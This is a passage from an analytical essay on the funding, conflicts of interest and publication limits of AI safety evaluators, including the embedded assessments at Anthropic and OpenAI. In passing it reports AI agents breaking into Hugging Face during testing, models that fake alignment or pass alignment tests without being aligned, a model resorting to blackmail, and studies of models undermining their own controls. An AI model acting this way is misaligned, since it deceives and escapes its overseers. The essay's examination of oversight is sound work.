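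Apollo Research believes that companies should pay evaluators a fair market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it never lets its fee depend on what it finds, and it refuses grants and investments from the companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot work on evaluating it. A fee for a defined job is probably safer than a gift that the evaluator hopes the company will repeat, and it makes the company that created the risk pay for testing. But the company can give its next contract to a more agreeable evaluator.

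Transformer found in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published conflict-of-interest policy covering gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. They may have had internal rules, and the lack of a published policy does not mean that they took such gifts, but an outsider could not check.

### Money from company shares

These policies are about to matter more, because many AI company employees are rich and plan to give money away. Anthropic's seven founders, who Forbes estimated each owned about 1.8% of the company, have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, each pledge would be worth about $5.4 billion. All seven would be worth about $37.8 billion, which Transformer puts at nearly four times the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's biggest funder. The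 pledges are not legally binding, and their value will change with the share price.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is larger than all these pledges together. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate published by the magazine Asterisk, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, estimated that the Foundation and Anthropic's donors hold about $400 billion, split roughly evenly between them. This is close to Nan Ransohoff's estimate. Giving away a tenth of it each year would mean about $40 billion in annual donations, he said. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of all charitable giving in the United States.

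The assets and the rate of giving in this calculation are both uncertain. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger, said that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. American private foundations must pay out about 5%. The table shows annual giving at three rates, using Berger's estimate of the assets, half that amount and double it.

| Value of the assets | Donors give 1.5% a year | Donors give 5% a year | Donors give 10% a year |
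|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| $400 billion | $6 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| $800 billion | $12 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |

Within this range, how fast donors give matters more than what their shares are worth. Reich worried that many donors would use donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Berger replied that such funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich roughly accepted that figure but pointed out that some accounts can still sit untouched for decades.

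Most of the money may go to other causes, such as global health. But 5% of $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than Manifund expected the 13 main AI safety grantmakers to give in 2026.

If this happens, people who examine AI companies will increasingly depend on the companies' success for their funding. Suppose a foundation owns $10 billion of shares in one AI company and gives away a tenth of its wealth each year, including $20 million to an evaluator. The evaluator reports a serious flaw, and the share price falls by 5%. The foundation loses $500 million, and its annual giving drops from $1 billion to $950 million. If it cuts every grant equally, the evaluator loses only $1 million.

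The evaluator in this example has little direct reason to keep quiet. The foundation has a much stronger incentive to avoid such reports, because this one cost it 25 times as much as the grant, and it could fund less damaging work next year. Selling the shares and investing elsewhere would remove this conflict, but that would be difficult for the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake is so large that a quick sale would probably push down the price.

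The general fall in AI shares that TNW warned of would hurt evaluators more, and it could come just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger, such as after a serious accident. Giving could also rise just as suddenly. Ransohoff thought it could approach $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

### Who paid for the investigation at OpenAI

TNW's example was Redwood Research's part in investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Coefficient's grant to Redwood was for work on AI control and on models that only pretend to share their trainers' goals. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt took part in the investigation under contract to METR, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR now lists him among its technical staff.

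OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but Wijk and colleagues disclosed using about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Coefficient's money comes from a Facebook fortune, which is not entirely separate from the industry because Facebook's parent company, Meta, also builds advanced AI. But that fortune is not a stake in the company being investigated. TNW's warning is therefore more accurate as a forecast than as a description of this case.

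OpenAI still had influence, because it controlled access and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues admitted they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. Their unusually candid admission shows the limits of independent funding, since the investigators had no OpenAI grant to lose but they and others would still need access again.

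### Employees as donors

Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, led work on the policy. He later noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits that might review these claims.

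Transformer's main fear is groupthink. Many people at the nonprofits that monitor AI companies already see the world much as Anthropic's employees do, and billions of dollars from those employees would make that outlook more dominant. Donors could have this effect without making any demands, just by funding work that seemed sensible to them, such as tests that fit into Anthropic's own safety policy, and passing over groups that want to halt AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She isn't neutral, since her group was turned down, and Coefficient could have other reasons to refuse. But Coefficient has acknowledged that its share of AI safety philanthropy is too large, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer and Asterisk both disclose that they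 receive money from Coefficient, so it also funds some of the journalism about this concentration.

Berger replies that the donors are individuals and Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". In his debate with Reich, he compared large gifts to small ones and said both involve people using their own money to pursue their own idea of a better world. Reich answered that a very rich donor also exercises power, and that the public should examine that power like any other.

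Berger is right that an employee's gift differs from a company's. Anthropic's managers cannot withdraw it, and a thousand donors are unlikely to all punish a researcher for the same paper. But people who own the same shares and have the same colleagues may still make similar choices. Transformer found that Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom it describes as champions of AI safety. People who cared only about their shares would probably not pay for stricter regulation of their own industry. But the donations were also broadly in line with their employer's position, since Anthropic had itself given $20 million to a group that backs Bores and other supporters of such regulation.

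An employee who worries about bias can let someone else choose the grants. Coefficient, for example, runs funds for donors who give more than $250,000 a year. The employee then no longer selects the work, but one funder becomes more likely to dominate. If employees all chose Coefficient for its good judgment, they would add to the concentration of funding it has asked others to reduce. Berger expects well under half of the new donors' money to follow the lead of organizations like his. Spreading gifts across several funds with conflicting views would be better for the field, though each donor would have to support some work they think is mistaken.

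Nonprofits that evaluate Anthropic's models are still safer refusing employee gifts, as METR does, because then nobody has to guess at a donor's motives. This rule would make less sense for a mathematician who works on alignment theory and never evaluates a company.

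## Does sponsorship change which questions are studied?

People who favor arm's-length funding assume that companies would otherwise influence what researchers study. A good test would compare the later work of researchers who won company grants with that of similar researchers who narrowly missed out, but nobody seems to have published one. There is better evidence on what companies' own researchers write about, and some on company-funded AI research in general. The published lists of safety grants also allow a rough comparison between sponsored and in-house topics.

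### Papers by companies and universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers by six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, searched the titles and abstracts for safety-related words, and used an OpenAI model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

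Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues split each paper and its citations equally among its authors. If a paper with 50 citations has two authors from Anthropic, one from Stanford and two from institutions outside the study, Anthropic gets 0.4 of a paper and 20 citations, Stanford gets 0.2 of a paper and 10 citations, and the rest is not counted.

By this count, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the company papers were cited more often (119,845 times compared with 78,858). Safety work made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' most influential safety papers were mainly about alignment and testing, while ethics and bias were much more prominent in the universities' work.

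Even among papers on similar topics, company papers were several times as likely as other papers to be in the most-cited 1%. Companies may therefore influence what other people study without sponsoring anyone, because researchers build on well-known papers. The true citation gap is probably larger, since the data omit OpenAI's main paper on InstructGPT, whose citations (about 13,000) would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

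Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for words related to eight subjects where AI products could cause harm in use. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The universities wrote more than twice as many papers overall, so the table also shows each group's number of papers on a subject per 1,000 it published.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 | Universities, per 1,000 |
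|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The companies wrote about misinformation, medicine and finance much less often than the universities did, and about most other subjects roughly as often. They wrote about false statements and coding errors at twice the universities' rate. Customers notice such errors and may stop paying, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who are not the company's customers.

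A keyword search is a crude measure, though. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers also counted as safety research, so much of the universities' lead may come from researchers building medical or financial tools. Strauss and colleagues also left out the system cards that companies publish with new models, and these reports discuss risks such as persuasion.

The data don't support the claim in the AI Disclosures Project's own summary, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), that 96% of the companies' safety research stops at concerns that arise before a product's release. The other 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which are not about safety, so it cannot be turned into a share of safety research. The same team used two AI models to estimate what share of the papers on testing dealt substantially with systems already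 in use, and the estimates ranged from 15% to 35%.

*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), a journal version, has the same totals but calls the 1,178 papers "risk and reliability" research, a better name because the category includes ordinary performance tests that many people would not call safety work. The AI Disclosures Project was set up to address the harms of unrestrained commercialization, so its researchers already suspected a commercial bias. One of its funders, the McGovern Foundation, also supports the industry's AI Safety Fund.

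### The approaches companies neglect

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers a narrower subject, technical research that could prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. The three researchers, who worked at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 and assigned each to one research approach.

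Four approaches accounted for 69 of the 80 papers. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, which includes newer versions of the 2017 method of training on human preferences. Another 19 were about interpretability, 10 about robustness (making models behave well in unfamiliar situations or under attack), and 9 about testing models for dangerous abilities or behavior.

Delaney and colleagues then considered whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does all three, but its greatest commercial benefit is that it makes chatbots more helpful. The incentives are much weaker for "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study how this happens. Such work could alarm the public and encourage regulation. If an accident followed, the company could also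 be legally negligent because it would have known of the danger. Only one of the 80 papers took this approach.

None of the papers was about multi-agent safety. If several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be hard to tell whose fault it was, so each company has less reason to prevent it. Delaney and colleagues expected slow progress on multi-agent safety, model organisms and "safety by design" unless someone else paid for the work. Safety by design tries to replace today's AI methods with ones that are easier to prove safe. There were no papers on AI control either, but Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it worked.

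In a comment on Stein-Perlman's forum post *IAPS* (2024), Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated that the search had missed about half of the company's papers in his field. He also thought the human feedback category was very broad. Delaney replied that the missing papers had not matched the search terms or appeared on the company's website, and that adding them by hand would have treated the companies inconsistently. The search also missed DeepMind's research on cooperation between AI agents, so the zero for multi-agent safety means only that such papers were rare.

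Paper counts also don't measure quality, and one important result may be worth more than a dozen routine ones. The counts leave out some safety research that companies keep private to avoid helping attackers or competitors. Robustness is probably less neglected than the counts suggest, because explaining how a company stops attacks may help people get around its defenses, which gives the company a reason not to publish.

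### Papers that technology companies fund

The study that most directly examines sponsorship covers AI research in general. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, using the acknowledgments to identify funders. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers, and public bodies or nonprofits about 51%. The rest did not name a funder.

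The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for those with no declared funding. Companies may choose researchers who are already well known, and many papers describe tools or datasets that other researchers have to cite, so company money did not necessarily make the papers better or more popular.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding. These figures are misleading because company-funded papers needed far fewer citations to count as high-impact. The threshold for each group was its h5-index, the largest number h for which h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. It was 570 for the company-funded papers and 893 for the others. The medians are a fairer comparison.

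The differences in subject matter were small. Ten fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, compared with 75% in papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72% in papers with no declared funding. Papers with public or nonprofit funding drew somewhat more on theoretical work. Company-funded papers also cited each other more than other papers cited them, by about two percentage points. But each of the other two groups favored its own papers even more, so this is poor evidence that company funding makes research unusually insular.

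Acknowledgments are also incomplete, because researchers may forget to mention a funder and a company can help with computing power or model access instead of money. More importantly, most of these papers were about subjects such as language processing and computer vision. A company could have little effect on the choice of topics in those fields but a large effect in AI safety, which has fewer funders.

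### What safety grantees study

The AI Safety Fund's 11 most recent grants show more directly what companies help outsiders study. The table groups the projects by approach, based on their titles and using Delaney and colleagues' categories. Some could fit in more than one row.

| Approach | In-house papers, 2022–2024 (of 80) | AI Safety Fund grants, 2025 (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | 0 |
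| Interpretability | 19 | 0 |
| Robustness | 10 | 1 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 6 |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | 0 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 0 |
| Safety by design | 2 | 0 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 0 |
| Model organisms | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 2 |
| AI control | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 1 |

The grantees' research differed from the companies' own. None of the grants was for human feedback or interpretability, which made up more than 60% of the in-house papers. Three went to multi-agent safety and AI control, on which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers. For example, a University of Illinois team is testing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer, and the Institute for Decentralized AI is studying how to oversee networks of agents.

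The sample is tiny, and the two columns cover different years. The fund's calls for proposals also explain much of the result, because the fund didn't ask for work on human feedback in any of them.

The fund had asked for work on AI-made media, a subject closely related to misinformation, but none of the 11 titles mentions it. The Frontier Model Forum did not say what the rejected proposals were about. Perhaps few good proposals on this subject arrived, or the reviewers preferred others. The fund could settle this by publishing how many applications it received and accepted on each subject.

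The Alignment Project's winners are different again. For example, LawZero's system with readable reasoning is closer to safety by design than to the methods that companies use in their products. Only two of the 80 company papers are about safety by design. These choices fit well with OpenAI's claim that it wanted to support ideas outside its own plans.

The Alignment Project's funding call limited applicants to dangers from misaligned systems. UK AISI asked how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", and how to design systems that would not attempt such actions. The project would not normally fund a study of whether chatbots give poor medical advice, for example. Because UK AISI, a government institute, set these limits, company control cannot be the whole reason that safety funders pay less attention to everyday harms.

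The same institute has a separate program for the effects of AI on society, including misinformation. *UK AISI Awards 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the program has awarded 20 grants worth about £4 million. That is about a seventh of the money in The Alignment Project. Company contributions explain part of the difference, but even without OpenAI's £5.6 million, The Alignment Project would be about five times as large as the program on societal effects.

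Companies have also paid outsiders for work that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, most clearly through Google DeepMind's multi-agent fund. Anthropic's fellows have shown how one model can pass harmful traits to another, a finding similar to those from research on model organisms. Sponsorship therefore seems to have widened the range of approaches to severe dangers. It has done less for research on everyday harms, although OpenAI's $2 million for work on AI and children is an exception.

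### Why the topics differ

Commercial interest helps explain why companies write a lot about human feedback and errors but less about misinformation. It doesn't easily explain the 19 papers on interpretability, which has only indirect commercial benefits. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may be the reason. Anthropic's researchers also pioneered model organisms, despite the legal and public relations risks.

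A company may also fail to study a product in use for more than one reason. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and users soon complained that it agreed with whatever they said. OpenAI admitted that it had no specific tests for tracking this behavior in deployment. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought the problem was an honest technical mistake, since OpenAI's culture valued useful answers more than keeping users hooked. The AI Disclosures Project replied that competition had still led OpenAI to release the update quickly, despite conflicting test results.

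Researchers' beliefs about catastrophe may also explain which questions they study. Strauss and colleagues argue that people who fear catastrophe tend to see the model itself as the source of danger and pay less attention to how businesses use it. This could explain why a government fund and company labs both concentrate on alignment, and it is consistent with researchers moving between philanthropy, universities and companies.

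But if beliefs alone determined the topics, more than three of the 80 company papers would probably be directly about AI systems that seek power, a central fear of people who worry about catastrophe. Delaney and colleagues point out that restraining this behavior could make AI agents less useful, which gives companies a reason to avoid it. More innocent explanations are that the models of the time were probably not capable enough to seek power in worrying ways, and that much other alignment research would also help to prevent it. The lack of papers on control is weaker evidence, because the approach was new and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that explicitly used the term.

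Researchers' ability to study a question also matters. Universities have medical schools, which helps explain their lead on medicine. But companies hold records of how millions of people use their products, so if ability were all that mattered, they should lead on most harms that appear in use. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have good reason not to publish such research, since records that reveal bias or manipulation could be used against them in court. Outside researchers have less to lose by publishing, but they cannot see the records.

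Time also limits what outsiders can study. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) mentions short testing windows as a problem for people who test models before release. A tester who has a model for a few days can run automated tests but cannot follow its users for months. Such a tester would choose quick tests even without company funding or a wish to please the company.

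## Can researchers publish results the company dislikes?

Researchers who can choose their own questions may still not be free to publish what they find. The best evidence on how sponsorship affects published results comes from medicine, where companies, governments and charities have paid for thousands of trials of similar products.

### Evidence from medicine

In 2017 Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international organization that assesses medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. A typical study grouped the trials of one class of drugs or devices by who had paid for them and counted how many in each group favored the product.

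Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that an earlier version of the review found industry studies less likely to report harms. The 2017 update had too little data on harms to confirm this.

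Industry-funded trials did about as well as others on standard measures of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so careless methods don't explain the gap. Companies may have tested their drugs against weak alternatives or left disappointing trials unpublished. They may also have paid mainly for trials of drugs that were likely to work, which would be sensible and honest.

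More recent clinical trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) favored the sponsor's product, compared with 85 of 106 trials (80%) that combined industry money with other funding. The gap is mildly encouraging for mixed funds like The Alignment Project, although it may exist because companies choose to fund trials of their most promising products alone.

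Research on animals is less clear. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that studies without industry money showed larger benefits from these cholesterol drugs. Industry-sponsored studies still reached favorable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28), but chance could explain that difference. A company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials has good reason to want accurate results from animal studies.

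The same distinction probably applies to AI. A test of a finished model resembles a late drug trial, because a bad result could delay a product that the company is ready to sell. Research on a new alignment method is more like the animal studies, because the company would hurt itself by relying on a method that didn't work. Companies are therefore probably most tempted to interfere with tests of their own models.

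Nobody can yet repeat the Cochrane analysis for AI safety because studies in the field rarely share a measure of success, whereas drug trials often address the same question about similar products. It is also not obvious which results favor the sponsor. For example, an experiment in which a company's model resorts to blackmail makes the model look bad but is good publicity for the company's safety team.

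### Employees who disagreed with their employers

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company about the risks of large language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they learn from their training text. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

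Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google had often approved papers at short notice. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticized the company to colleagues.

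The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out in March 2021 anyway, but Google's other researchers had seen what might happen to them if they published an unwelcome paper. There was also evidence of a wider policy. In December 2020, Reuters journalists Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked authors at least three times not to cast its technology in a negative light.

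Google's other AI lab, Google DeepMind, later made it harder to publish too. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that the lab held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One employee said the company had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look bad compared with OpenAI's GPT-4.

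The same employee said Google DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. This suggests the company wanted to avoid trouble in general, not just criticism of its own products. Google DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing, and a person close to the company said the new rules spared researchers from spending time on papers it would never approve. Commercial secrecy is a reasonable motive for holding back a new training technique, but a poor one for holding back evidence that a product is less safe than its competitors.

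OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 amid a dispute over information shared with METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). He was also first author on the joint paper in which researchers asked companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. The three said afterward that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise to let evaluators work inside the company. In a statement to NPR in November, OpenAI defended its program for evaluators and said it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time.

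Any company can forbid its staff to share confidential material with outsiders without permission. But an evaluator depends on employees to point out what matters, and employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs will probably volunteer less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

### What outside testers used to sign

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers could use their work in research papers only if OpenAI first approved each paper in writing. Results from unreleased models were confidential, as were the contract terms.

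If a tester found a flaw so serious that OpenAI canceled a model's release, the tester would need special permission to describe it, because the model would never become public. A less serious finding about a model that OpenAI later sold would be easier to publish. Under the terms in one excerpt, most confidentiality ended after two years, though not for trade secrets, and by then the model would be out of date.

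OpenAI said it reviewed papers to protect confidential information and check facts, and listed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that came out after such a review. The review could have little effect, as with METR's report on GPT-5. Sato, who worked on that report, wrote that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and the background to an interim report. None of them affected METR's conclusions.

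Anthropic's older terms were just as restrictive. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review for METR or blocked its publication. It did neither, and METR changed only some wording and a point of method after hearing Anthropic's comments. The veto could still have mattered, because a reviewer who knows the company can block a report has a reason to write one it won't want to block.

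### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. The METR staff use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can no longer veto METR's reports. METR may say when Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on the missing material. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

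Three weeks later, METR published its first assessment under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI that helps build its successors could leave people less time to make them safe. The assessment gives METR's main conclusions about risk in full, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

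The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement sounded more certain than the private one, though it was not false. METR could show this difference only because it had read both.

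Readers still have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. Cotra (2026) had explained why that is a problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on a company's alignment tests may simply have learned to pass them. An evaluator of advanced AI has to rely on judgment much more than an accountant, who can check a company's books against agreed rules. If the evidence is secret, other researchers cannot challenge that judgment or learn from it.

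Anthropic still has a serious reason for the redactions. If METR published details that helped other companies automate their research, it could add to the danger it was investigating. But a company could make the same argument about almost any evidence of fast progress, so a ruling on each redaction by an independent person who could read the full report would be more convincing than Anthropic's own decision.

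### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them. The table compares the terms of these agreements with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
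|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Its own conclusions, after any redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, after any redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind, and the records of monitoring it | Its findings, after any redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and some of OpenAI's alignment tests | Results on released models only |
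| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December, but intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment. METR can choose what to look for in the training run that OpenAI has agreed to open up.

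OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are a useful protection, but an unfavorable finding about an unreleased model will usually contain some confidential information that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove.

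Information from OpenAI employees is harder for Apollo to publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of the rule. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If neither happens, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm it and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether some of the evidence against it is published.

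Transluce faces a tighter restriction. It will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These models can be dangerous even before they are released. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing. The OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety at the company will receive the complete report. The committee could act on the results, but the public could not judge whether action was needed.

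Transluce has an unusually strong right to describe how it worked. It will report every request for access, whether OpenAI granted it, and how any refusal affected the findings. It can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. OpenAI had to approve the Transluce staff taking part, and may screen them for security and conflicts of interest.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its September principles for outside assessments, wanted companies to have time to fix problems before results are published. Security researchers often give software makers this time because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. The case for delay is much weaker if the finding is that a company broke its own safety rules, since that gives attackers nothing to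 exploit.

### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered payment or free use of its models to all its outside testers, and that payment never depended on the results. Some testers decline the money. Transluce is taking no payment for its six weeks at OpenAI, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. According to Barnes, METR accepts only free use of the companies' models.

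Even an evaluator on a fixed fee may hope to be hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real emissions were higher. In the experiment, some factories got randomly chosen auditors who received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that someone would check their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

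The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered. AI evaluations are also harder to check than chimney readings, and random assignment would be difficult because few organizations have the skill to evaluate AI. But AI companies could pay into a common fund without choosing who receives the money. None of the arrangements in the table works this way.

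Goodfire has a less independent role than the other three. It will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do valuable safety research at OpenAI, but counting it as a fourth independent assessor makes the program look stronger than it is.

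A future job can be a conflict of interest too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure of conflicts and for "cool off" periods. Such periods generally make people wait before moving between jobs with conflicting loyalties, which gives an evaluator less reason to please a possible employer. Transluce's summary of its own terms does not mention a waiting period. Anthropic again asks, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that its evaluators have no financial interest in the company.

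### Altman's promise of employee-like access

After Amodei promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside Anthropic, Sam Altman said OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". Two months later, many safety researchers said that OpenAI's program fell well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group called Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had narrow assignments, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would be unlikely to use this channel.

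Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has a grievance, but Transluce agrees with him about the terms, writing that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's, because some of the worst risks arise inside a company before release and models may behave differently when they notice a test. Apollo then accepted less access, presumably because it preferred limited access to none.

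OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this sort of evaluation, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. Assessors can learn more about one question through a focused investigation than six people can by looking around a large company, but they cannot easily discover that OpenAI has asked the wrong question.

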